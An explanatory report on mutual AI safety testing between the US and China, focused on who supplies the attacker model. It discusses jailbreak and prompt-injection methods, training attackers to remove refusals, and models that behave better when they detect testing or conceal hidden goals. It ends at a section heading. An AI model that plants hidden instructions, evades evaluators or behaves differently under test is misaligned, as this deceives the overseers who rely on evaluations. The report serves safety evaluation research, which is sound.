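# Who supplies the attacker model when rival states test each other's AI systems

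## What is an attacker model, and why does it matter who supplies it?

An attacker model is an AI model that writes probes meant to make another model, called the target model, fail, and adapts them to the target's answers. A probe can be a single message, a long conversation or a task to carry out with software tools. A failure is an answer or action that breaks a rule the testers set beforehand, such as giving working help with a biological weapon or breaking into a computer system that the target's instructions put off limits. Using an attacker model is a form of red-teaming, in which a tester plays the adversary to find weaknesses before a real one does.

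A company testing its own model can choose any attacker model it likes, but the choice becomes contentious when the tester and the developer belong to rival states. Suppose the United States wants to know whether a Chinese model would help someone attack a power grid, and China wants to know the same about an American model. Each country is the verifying state in one test and the tested state in the other. Whoever supplies the attacker model can influence how many failures a test reveals.

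A test with an attacker model runs as a loop:

1. The testers give the attacker a goal, which is a particular rule for the target to break.
2. The attacker writes a probe and sends it to the target.
3. The target answers, and a judge (a person, a program or a further model) decides whether the answer counts as a failure.
4. If it does not, the attacker reads the answer, often together with a score from the judge, and revises the probe.
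5. The loop stops when the judge records a failure or when the attempts run out.

The testers then move on to the next goal. The attack success rate is the share of goals on which the attacker makes the target fail within the set number of attempts. If the testers set 200 goals with 50 attempts each, and the attacker succeeds on 30 goals, the rate is 15% at 50 attempts.

Perez, Huang and colleagues showed in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) that one language model could write test questions for another while a classifier judged the replies. They found tens of thousands of offensive replies from a large chatbot. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), Chao, Robey and colleagues had their attacker model rewrite its prompt after each failed attempt, and it often succeeded in fewer than twenty attempts.

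The older alternative is a fixed list of questions. It is cheap, and scores are easy to compare because every model gets the same questions. But a developer who has seen the list can train a model to refuse those exact questions without fixing the underlying weakness, so a rephrased question still gets through. This is almost unavoidable between states, because the test usually runs on the tested state's premises, where its engineers can record every question during the first test and train against the list before the second. An attacker model writes new probes each time, so there is no fixed list to train against. But if the tested state gets a copy of the attacker, it can run the copy for months and train its model against whatever the copy tends to try.

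Who supplies the attacker also matters more when a test finds nothing than when it finds a failure. A found failure is a recorded probe and answer that both sides can run again, so it hardly matters who wrote the probe, provided that the two states agree on what counts as breaking the rule. A clean result, in which the attacker found nothing, is much weaker evidence. The target may be safe, or the attacker may have missed failures that a stronger one would find. A state that receives a clean result therefore has to ask where the attacker came from.

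### What "supplying the attacker" includes

The attacker is more than one file, and a state could supply some parts of it and leave others to its rival.

- The weights are the numbers that training sets and that make up the model itself. Whoever holds them can run the attacker in private, study it, or retrain it to be worse.
- The training data determine what the attacker has learned to try, and on which models it has practised.
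- The software around the model passes messages back and forth, stores earlier attempts, gives the attacker its tools and writes the log. Someone who deletes the stored attempts after every round has turned an adaptive attacker into a guesser without touching the weights.
- Computing power means the chips, and also the building they stand in. A large attacker on too few chips may get through only a fraction of the planned test.
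- The number of queries sets how long the attacker may go on trying.
- The judge decides what goes into the record as a failure. A lenient judge hides failures and an overstrict one invents them. Because the attacker often steers by the judge's scores, a bad judge also sends the search in the wrong direction.

The number of queries an attacker is allowed greatly affects whether a test exposes a weakness. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1%, the chance of exposing the weakness would be about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred, and over 99% after five hundred. The formula is only a rough guide, because real attackers learn from earlier attempts, so the attempts are not independent. Even so, a tested state that accepted the strongest attacker in the world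 but limited it to ten queries would have conceded fairly little.

The two governments are already in dispute over chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access further, including to chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. An American team wanting to run a large attacker model on top-grade chips inside a Chinese laboratory might first need its own government's permission.

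### Authentication and certification

In arms control, states make two checks on an instrument before they rely on it. The verifying side checks that it reports accurately, which is called authentication, and the tested side checks that it is safe to admit and leaks no secrets, which is called certification. Negotiators developed these checks for inspection equipment at nuclear and chemical sites, but both apply to an attacker model with little change.

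The verifying state wants an attacker model that attacks as hard as it can. It also wants to know that the model running in the test is the one it approved, that nobody has weakened it, and that the log contains every probe and every answer.

The tested state has other worries. It wants to know that the attacker model cannot send anything out of the building except the agreed results, and that it has no abilities beyond its task, such as breaking into the network it runs on. Even the agreed results are sensitive. A rival developer could use a transcript with many thousands of answers to train an imitation of the target, and anyone who has the list of failures knows which attacks work.

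These demands conflict over access. To certify the attacker, the tested state would like to inspect it and run it for a while, but this would show that state what the attacker will try. To authenticate the attacker, the verifying state would like to keep it secret until the last moment and be the last to handle it, which is just what the tested state fears from foreign software. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, solves part of the problem by letting both states confirm that the attacker is the same file they examined earlier. They can't use it to check whether the file was any good, or harmless, when they examined it. Inspectors can't yet determine everything a model can do from its weights.

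In mutual testing, each state is both tester and tested, so a state that insists on bringing a sealed attacker model into its rival's laboratory must expect its rival to do the same. This should moderate both states' demands, though less so if one believes its attacker models are much better than the other's.

There are four candidates for the supplier:

- The verifying state could bring its own attacker, which it trusts to try hard and which the tested state has every reason to fear.
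- The tested state could provide one, which protects its secrets and leaves the verifying state wondering whether the attacker is really trying.
- The two states could train one attacker together, so that both know what is in it and both know how to prepare for it.
- A neutral third party, such as another government or an international body, could provide one, in which case both states have to trust the third party.

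### Where the US and China stood in late 2026

Washington and Beijing have announced no arrangement of these kinds, but they have begun to talk. In September 2026 a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). At their Washington summit later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about the technology's "risks and benefits", with the next meeting by November, and on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

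On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in prepared remarks in New York that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Exchanging testing practices is different from mutual testing. In an exchange, American officials might explain how their evaluators test a model for hacking ability, and Chinese officials might do the same. Each side would then decide whether to test its own models. Neither would get access to the other's model or have to believe the other's reported results. No attacker model would pass between them, so the question of who supplies it wouldn't arise. The exchange could still help prepare for mutual testing, because two states that have compared their definitions of a failure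 are closer to agreeing on a judge.

The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November seems to have produced less on testing than Bessent's remarks promised. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for stronger communication and coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC about an understanding that no major military operation should start without a human involved. The Straits Times' account of his remarks included nothing about testing models. VOA noted that the military understanding appeared in no written statement released after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

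Trump said on 20 November that the United States and China could work together on safeguards, and that the United States was in the lead and China second, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In the same article, Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, read the American position as an attempt to manage risks jointly while keeping the technological advantage. If he is right, that position complicates mutual testing, because a capable attacker model is itself advanced technology, and handing one over gives away some of the advantage.

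Officials scheduled another session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, which named Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent as the heads of the delegations at the September session. No public account of the November session's results, if it took place, has surfaced. Three days before the planned date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next topic worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported that Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

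A testing treaty is unlikely to come from this soon. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on a more immediate problem. If one country's AI agents got into the other's sensitive infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A state with that worry will scrutinize any foreign attacker model it is asked to run on its computers.

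### What studies of AI verification say about evaluations

Outside evaluations of AI models today take place mostly inside one country or between allies, and they depend heavily on the developer's good faith. The developer chooses which version of the model the evaluator sees and runs the computers that answer the queries. It can usually tell which queries come from the evaluator, so a dishonest developer could route them to a more cautious copy of the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors miss too much if they can only send queries and read answers, and that they need access to the model's inner workings and information about how the developer built it.

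The newest American arrangement does not remove this dependence. Six US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to TNOnline's *EUA*. Auditors hired by the companies may be good enough for a government that can turn to courts and regulators, but Beijing would have little reason to trust one that OpenAI had hired.

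Research on verification between distrustful states has mostly focused on other problems. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods, including satellite observation and data centre inspections, for detecting unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. Both violations concern what a state builds, and a state could commit neither and still have a model that helps anyone who asks to make a weapon.

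*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the problem. One of its examples is a rule that lets states deploy powerful models widely only after someone has evaluated the risks and found them manageable. The paper proposes six layers of verification, which rely on security features in AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. It warns that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. If the layers worked, a verifying state could have some confidence that an evaluation took place and that it covered the right model. The state would still need a reason to think that the evaluator had looked hard enough for risks, and no known published study settles who should supply the attacker model for that search.

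## How much does the result depend on the strength of the attacker?

Both states can rerun a failure, whoever built the attacker that found it. Models answer with some randomness, so a failure may not recur every time, but repeated runs soon show whether it is real. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a test procedure raises a false alarm with probability *ε*, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model can do the harmful thing by 1/*ε*, regardless of the attacker's strength. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the odds rise a hundredfold.

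For a clean result it is decisive. Let *p* now stand for the probability, before the test, that the target has a particular flaw, and *q* for the chance that the attacker finds the flaw if it is there. A clean result can come about because the flaw is there and the attacker missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*), or because there was no flaw to find, which has probability 1 − *p*. The probability that the target has the flaw after all is the chance of a miss divided by the chance of any clean result:

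*p*(1 − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *q*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose the verifying state starts with *p* at 0.5. If the attacker finds such flaws nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw to about 9%. If the attacker finds them only one time in five, the probability falls only to about 44%. Rival states may well begin with more suspicion, so the table also gives figures for a state that is 80% sure of the flaw beforehand.

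| Attacker's chance of finding the flaw (*q*) | Flaw still there, if *p* was 50% | Flaw still there, if *p* was 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 44% | 76% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 9% | 29% |
| 99% | 1% | 4% |

The formula assumes that a safe target never produces a recorded failure, but an overstrict judge records failures against safe models too. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure records failures against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. If the chance of a flaw was 50% before the test, a clean result would still leave a 40% chance, despite the procedure's high success rate against unsafe models.

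### How much a long run of failed attempts shows

Statisticians use a rule of thumb called the rule of three. If an attacker makes *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, one can be 95% confident that its success rate is below roughly 3/*n*. This is because, with a true success rate of *s*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *s*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *s* is about 3/*n*. If all 520 attempts fail, one can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174.

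This limit applies only to that attacker, with those goals and that judge. A stronger attacker might break the same target in half its attempts, and the 520 misses would not be evidence against that possibility.

The attempts must also be independent, and an adaptive attacker's attempts are not. Kaur argues that a tester who sends a hundred probes, each based on the answer to the last, has run one trial. By that count, an attacker that makes 300 attempts in one continuous campaign and finds nothing has an *n* of 1, and the 95% limit on its success rate is 95%, which is useless. If it ran 300 separate campaigns, each with no memory of the others, the limit would be 1%. Two states reading a test report would need to know which took place.

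Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, thinks a clean result can be stronger evidence than a found failure when the misbehaviour is common. Kaur considers a list of 520 prompts used to distinguish a model that misbehaves at a given rate from one that misbehaves half as often. At a rate of 1%, a clean result is about 1.4 times as strong evidence as a single harmful answer, since several harmful answers would be expected. The two are equal at a rate of about 0.13%. At one in ten thousand, the single harmful answer is about 26 times as strong as the clean result. Nobody has measured well how often current models would give real help with a biological weapon, but a state would worry about such help even if it were very rare. A fixed list of feasible length proves little about behaviour that rare. Kaur's solution is a more discriminating procedure, one that usually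 succeeds against unsafe models and seldom against safe ones, and a strong adaptive attacker can be such a procedure.

### Measuring an attacker before relying on it

States can estimate *q* by running the attacker against a model they know has the flaw. Medical researchers call this a positive control. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

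Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, made this kind of measurement for computer break-ins. Four AI models each made 100 attacks on an ordinary server with three deliberate weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite exploited all three in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen model in 25. If these success rates were the values of *q* in a safety test, and the flaw was as likely to be present as absent beforehand, the chance that it was present after a clean result would be 13% with the best attacker and 43% with the worst.

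The attackers failed for different reasons. The Qwen model declared the job finished too early in 52 of its runs, and GPT-4o-mini reached its limit of 25 steps in 23 runs. An overload at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, cut short 39 of Claude's runs. Claude succeeded in all its other runs, but the totals make it look like a mediocre attacker because they count the interrupted runs as failures. The verifying state would therefore want to measure the attacker on the tested state's computers as well as on its own.

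A positive control covers only the kinds of flaw that someone has put into the reference model. Also, if the real target detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, a *q* measured on the reference model will be too high.

### What happens when the target is more capable

A verifying state may have to test a model that is more capable than any attacker model it owns. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on this situation, from tests of more than 600 pairs of attacker and target.

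The 22 attackers were open-weight models from families including Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen. Most commercial and open models refuse to attack another model, so the researchers first retrained each attacker on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove its refusals, then checked that its general ability had barely changed. The 29 targets included many of the same models with their safety training intact, as well as closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which outsiders can query but not download.

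Each attacker tried to draw harmful answers to 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, with about 25 attempts per request. The study used four published methods. One is the prompt-rewriting loop of Chao, Robey and colleagues. Another branches into several rewrites at each step and keeps the most promising. The third uses persuasion techniques, and the fourth escalates gradually over a conversation. A judge that took no part in the attacks scored every answer, and the researchers kept the success rate of the best method for each pair of attacker and target.

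An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its capability, as measured by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. Scores in social-science subjects such as psychology predicted attacking ability better than scores in science and engineering, perhaps because these attacks work largely by persuasion.

For each pair the researchers then calculated a capability gap. They converted each exam score *x* into log-odds, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), and subtracted the target's value from the attacker's. The gap, *δ*, is zero when the two models are equally capable and negative when the target is ahead. The median curve that they fitted across targets, leaving out a few with a poor fit, is:

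success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(0.79 − 1.73*δ*))

By this curve, an attacker that scores the same as its target on the exam would succeed on about 31% of requests. The best attacker in the study, which scored 62%, would succeed on about 9% against a target that scores 80%. The measured rates followed the same pattern. The highest success rate against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, then quickly once the target scored higher. Attackers that scored far below their targets, such as 15% against 85%, never succeeded on more than 20% of requests. A curve fitted only to Qwen targets also predicted the results for the closed frontier models quite well.

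The three Llama 2 models and the smallest Llama 3 did not fit the trend, resisting even attackers far more capable than they were. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that safety training was the reason. The Llama 2 models are so cautious that they sometimes refuse harmless requests, and the small Llama 3 seems to have been trained against attacks. Later Llama models followed the trend again. The exceptions matter for a verifying state because they show that even a much stronger attacker can find little when a weak target is well defended. They also leave some doubt about how well defended the target is, since training against familiar attacks may protect a model against few others.

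### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

The models in that study are now old. Its most capable target was OpenAI's o3, and its attackers were even older. No known study has repeated the experiment at the same scale with models from 2026.

Nathanson, Matuszek and Williams (2025) came closest to a replication in *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*. They ran about 6,000 short exchanges between models of 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters, measuring strength by size instead of exam scores. The average harmfulness of the answers rose with the ratio of the attacker's size to the target's, with a correlation of 0.51. This supports the general pattern but leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained, and the researchers warn that larger models also differ in their data and safety training.

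Harm scores varied almost twice as much from attacker to attacker as from target to target. Much of this variation came from attackers' refusals to attack, which Nathanson and colleagues, unlike Panfilov and colleagues, kept in the data. One small Llama model refused 59% of the time, and a large Qwen model 0.3%. A state that used an off-the-shelf model as its attacker could therefore get low harm scores because the attacker refused to attack.

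Size alone doesn't protect a target model. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), an attack that searches through many branching conversations succeeded on at least 97% of goals against both the smallest of ten targets (12 billion parameters) and the largest (a trillion). The most resistant target was Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of that trillion-parameter model.

The kind of failure under test can also matter more than the general strength of the models. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another and themselves in 945 runs. The attackers succeeded in 8% of runs against Opus, 10% against GPT-5.4 and 17% against Gemini. A further experiment used Opus as the only attacker, with 60 runs per target. As a target, Opus failed to protect a secret 38 times, compared with 14 times for GPT-5.4 and 12 for Gemini. In another scenario,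 Gemini failed 47 times, GPT-5.4 once and Opus never, so no single number for the gap between two models could predict both results.

Training a model specifically to attack makes the curve even less reliable. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that exam scores don't reflect such training. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes a model trained to plant hidden instructions in material that an AI agent reads. With further training, its success rate within ten attempts rose from 6.1% to 45.0% of tasks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes another specially trained attacker, which outperformed both human testers and frontier models without such training on tasks it had not practised. The capability gap is therefore a fair guide to how well general-purpose models attack but a poor one for specially trained attackers.

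### Why success rates from different tests rarely compare

Two governments that have tested each other's models can meaningfully compare attack success rates only if the tests used the same attacker, the same number of attempts and the same judge. Published research has often gone wrong on these points.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a claim that one attack method succeeded on 89% of goals and an older one on only 31%. The newer method had 392 answers per goal to choose from, while the older one had a single answer. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the extra tries alone might explain the gap. To test the effect of repeated tries, they sent plain harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no attack method and with the randomness of its answers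 turned up. The model gave at least one answer that counted as harmful for 83% of the requests.

Even a single dataset can yield very different success rates. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts to defeat 30 challenges on their company's website, where mostly human users practise attacks on language models. Fewer than 2% of the attempts succeeded, but when a user took up a challenge, they eventually solved it 49% of the time. A government that wanted its model to look safe could truthfully report the 2%, and its rival the 49%.

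The judge can change the result as much as the attempts do. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave the same answers from two Llama models to eight automated judges, and the success rates came out anywhere from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge put the older model's rate at 4.4% and the newer model's at 1.9%. Another put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, which reverses the order. A human annotator found little difference between the two. (Only the second judge's difference was statistically significant once the researchers had corrected for the number of comparisons.)

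All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, nearly all of which they judged harmless. But they split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the annotator had marked as real failures. Some judges were clearly mistaken. For example, one flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Others applied a different idea of harm, and two states could disagree in the same way in good faith.

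Agreeing on one judge helps, but it isn't enough if the judge makes different mistakes on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge tends to raise false alarms on the first system's answers and miss failures in the second's, it can still report failure rates of 60% and 46%. A judge from one country might easily make such uneven errors when grading answers in the other's language or house style.

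Changing the attacker causes the same problem. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports 620 confirmed harmful answers from Claude Fable 5 and 1,282 from the later Fable 5.1. The testers used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1 and ran only part of one campaign against Fable 5. The newer model may be less safe, but the increase could also come from the change of attacker or the unfinished campaign.

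This confusion would be normal in mutual testing if each side brought its own attacker. Suppose an American attacker succeeded on 15% of goals against a Chinese model, and a Chinese attacker on 5% against an American one. The American model might be safer, or the Chinese attacker might be weaker. To find out which, testers would have to run both attackers against both models under the same conditions.

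### What this means for the state that is behind

The state with the weaker models would get the less informative result. Suppose the leading state's models score 80% on the exam and the other state's score 62%. By the median curve of Panfilov and colleagues, the leader's attacker would succeed on about 68% of goals and the trailing state's attacker on about 9%, even if both targets had equally good safety training. The leader would find many failures in its rival's models. The trailing state would find few in the leader's and shouldn't trust that result, but the leader could present it as proof of safety.

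Open-weight models would probably not make up the difference. Any state can download one and remove its refusals, but Panfilov and colleagues also checked their curve on closed frontier models, and all of these outscored their best open-weight attacker. The gap changes with every release, so the two states would have to measure it at the time of the test.

The trailing state has better options than waiting to catch up. It could train a specialist attacker, given how much training achieved in *Climbing the Hill*. It could also bargain for more attempts. An attacker with a tenth of the chance of success per attempt needs about ten times as many attempts to do as well, if the attempts are roughly independent. More attempts won't help with a flaw that the attacker has no chance of finding, and a clean result doesn't indicate whether the target has such a flaw.

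## What if the attacker was trained against one family of models?

A specialist attacker has to practise on a target model, and what it learns depends on which one. Developers usually train attackers by reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a group of probes for one goal, and each probe earns a reward of one if it succeeds and zero if it fails. The training software then adjusts the attacker's weights so that it writes more probes like the successful ones.

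Suppose an American team trains an attacker against an American model. The attacker is rewarded only for approaches that work on that model, so it gradually stops trying ones that fail, even if they would work on every Chinese model. It gets the full reward for approaches that work only because of a quirk in the American model, so it uses them more and more.

A practice target can also be too hard to learn from. The usual training methods compare each probe with the others in its group, so a group in which every probe fails teaches the attacker nothing, and neither does a group in which every probe succeeds. If each probe succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that a group of *k* probes contains both successes and failures is:

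1 − (1 − *s*)^*k* − *s*^*k*

With groups of eight, this chance is 57% when *s* is 10%, but only 0.8% when *s* is 0.1%. The small attacker in *Climbing the Hill* made no progress when it trained directly against two OpenAI models from the GPT-5.6 series, because it never succeeded. Its developers had to start it on easier targets. Two attackers that differed only in their first practice target later succeeded on 87.5% and 1.4% of tasks against the same model.

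### OpenAI's GPT-Red

The largest published effort to train an attacker is OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026. OpenAI trained it mostly in prompt injection, which means planting hidden instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. It had less training in drawing out answers that a model should refuse.

In each practice round of *GPT-Red*, software chose a task, a target model and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking the user's private data. The attacker could change one thing that the target would read, such as a search result. It tested drafts on the target before submitting a final version, and earned a reward if that version worked and kept to the rules. The target earned a reward for ignoring the attack and finishing its task. OpenAI trained both models on the outcome, a method known as self-play. Whenever the target learned to resist one kind of attack, the attacker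 had to find another.

OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it to attack a varied group of target models. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for the company's recent production models.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public competition in which people had attacked AI agents. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human testers in 13%, according to the company's announcement of *GPT-Red*. GPT-5.5 without the special training did about as well as the humans when it couldn't try drafts of its attack on the target. It did much better when it could, but still fell short of GPT-Red. In a second comparison, on ten data-theft tasks, the two models did equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 made little progress on the harder ones. OpenAI adds that people may still think of kinds of attack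 that GPT-Red would not consider.

OpenAI also tried narrower kinds of training. When it trained only the attacker and kept the target fixed, the attacker did well against that target but worse against others, and it was more likely to settle on one style of attack. OpenAI gives no figures for this. In early self-play runs with a single target, the attacker also often ended up using one narrow class of attacks.

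In another early run, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then replayed the attacks that had worked on each model against the other eight. They did not always work. OpenAI takes this as a good sign because it suggests that the attacker had tailored its attacks to each target. For two states testing each other's models, replaying the probes that broke one country's model is therefore a poor test of the other's. The same attacker might have found different probes if it could have queried the second model.

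The only target models OpenAI names are its own, so we can't tell from this study how GPT-Red would do against Qwen or DeepSeek. OpenAI also didn't train it to look for hidden goals, which are aims a model conceals while it behaves well under test. The company keeps GPT-Red in-house to keep it away from malicious users, but this also prevents outsiders from running the missing tests.

### What happens when the practice target changes

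*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) compared attackers trained against different companies' models. Each attacker was a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained against one of three targets: Qwen3-8B itself, Google's Gemma 3, or Mixtral from the French company Mistral. The researchers then tested the attackers on Qwen and Gemma. The attackers had trained on 15 goals, such as making the target produce insults or threats. The test included six further goals they had not trained on, most of them about harmful or faulty code.

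The attacker with the best scores during development was trained against Gemma. It succeeded 85% of the time on the goals used in training, compared with 34% for Qwen3-8B without this training. On new goals it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the untrained model. An attacker trained against Qwen reached 38% on the new goals, though it had scored lower during development. A state that chose its attacker by its scores on familiar goals would have chosen the one that did worse on new goals.

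Attackers trained on other models transferred less well to Gemma than to Qwen on the goals they had practised, but this pattern did not seem to hold on the new goals.

Some of the fall from 85% to 29% comes from the scoring. A language model judged the practised goals, while simple pattern-matching programs judged the new ones. On some new goals every attacker scored zero because the automatically written instructions no longer matched what these programs checked for.

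Attackers can also become tuned to a judge. In an earlier experiment, Padmakumar and colleagues rewarded an attacker whenever a program detected code in the target's answer, as a stand-in for malware. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script "for security purposes", which usually produced some code and earned the reward. If a state trains its attacker with its own judge and the two states then agree to use a different judge, the attacker may do worse than it did in training.

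### Do attackers carry over between American and Chinese models?

Two studies from 2026 tested this directly, one from China and one from the United States. The Chinese study, *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), trained attackers to steer a conversation of up to five turns towards an answer that the target should refuse. The table gives success rates for a single conversation, averaged over three collections of harmful requests.

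| Practice target | Success against Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | Success against gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Success against Llama 3.1 (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 91% | 43% | 41% |
| gpt-oss | 87% | 80% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| gpt-oss and Llama 3.1 | 90% | 84% | 87% |

The attacker trained against Qwen2.5, the Chinese model, lost more than half its success rate against the American models. The attackers trained against an American model did almost as well against Qwen2.5 as the attacker trained against it. Nationality doesn't explain this well, since the attacker trained against gpt-oss also did much worse against Llama, and both models are American. The researchers suggest that Qwen2.5 has weaker safety training, so an attacker can beat it without learning much that works against other models. If they are right, the state with better-defended domestic models is better placed to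 train attackers.

The American study, *Climbing the Hill*, trained its attacker only against OpenAI models. It then ran the attacker, with no further training, against six models that had not been used in training.

| New target | Developer | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | DeepSeek (China) | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with extra training against prompt injection | Alibaba (China) | 87.1% |
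| GPT-6-Luna | OpenAI (US) | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | Meta (US) | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | Z.ai (China) | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | Google (US) | 21.8% |

Before training, the same attacker, a small Qwen model, succeeded on 0.2% of these tasks against Muse Spark and on none against the other models. So much of what it learned from OpenAI's models works on other companies' models. Vulnerability again did not divide clearly by country, since one Chinese model was the easiest target and another was nearly the hardest.

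GLM and Gemini may look like the safest of the six only because they are the least like the models that the attacker practised on. The researchers checked this for Muse Spark, but not for GLM or Gemini. After further training against Muse Spark, the attacker's success rate on that model rose from 35.5% to 82.3%.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports good transfer between Llama and a Mistral model, but with a simpler kind of learner that only works out which ready-made instructions to combine.

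Language could widen the gap between families. Padmakumar and colleagues neither trained nor tested their attackers specifically for languages other than English. A Chinese model could have flaws that appear only in Chinese, and training in English would not have rewarded an attacker for finding them. To measure this effect, two states would need to test their own attackers with the same goals in both languages.

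### An attacker trained at home may miss foreign flaws

A verifying state will find it easiest to train its attacker against its own country's models, because it can run them as often as it likes and its developers can supply versions that nobody else has. An attacker that is strong against those models may then find little in a rival's laboratory, even if nobody has cheated.

Suppose the verifying state thinks there is a 50% chance that the target has a particular flaw, and that the two Muse Spark success rates are the attacker's chances of finding it. If an attacker that had never practised on Muse Spark found nothing, the chance that the flaw is there would still be 39%. If the attacker had practised on Muse Spark and found nothing, the chance would be 15%.

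Tuning would add to any disadvantage from the capability gap. A trailing state whose domestic models are also poorly defended would have a weaker attacker and worse targets to train it against.

### An attacker trained on the rival's models makes the rival look worse

The verifying state could instead practise on models its rival has already released. This is good preparation for finding flaws, but it becomes unfair when the two states compare their scores.

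With the original attacker from *Climbing the Hill*, Muse-Spark-1.2 looks safer than GPT-6-Luna, at 35.5% against 47.3%. If one state tested Muse-Spark-1.2 with the attacker that had practised on it, and the other tested GPT-6-Luna with the original attacker, the figures would be 82.3% and 47.3%. GPT-6-Luna would then look safer, although neither model had changed.

American teams can train an attacker against Chinese models more easily than Chinese teams can train one against American models. Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their leading models, so an American team can practise on them in private and without limit. The leading American models are mostly closed, so a Chinese team would have to send its practice queries to the American developer, which could notice them and cut the team off.

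American open-weight models would partly make up for this. The attacker that He and colleagues trained on gpt-oss succeeded on 76% of requests against OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1-mini and 71% against GPT-4o. Both are old by now, and a current closed model might share less with gpt-oss.

If the states insist on comparing scores, each attacker should get the same amount of practice on each target before the test. Otherwise, the states should publish only the failures, without ranking the models.

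### Tuning as a way to weaken an attacker

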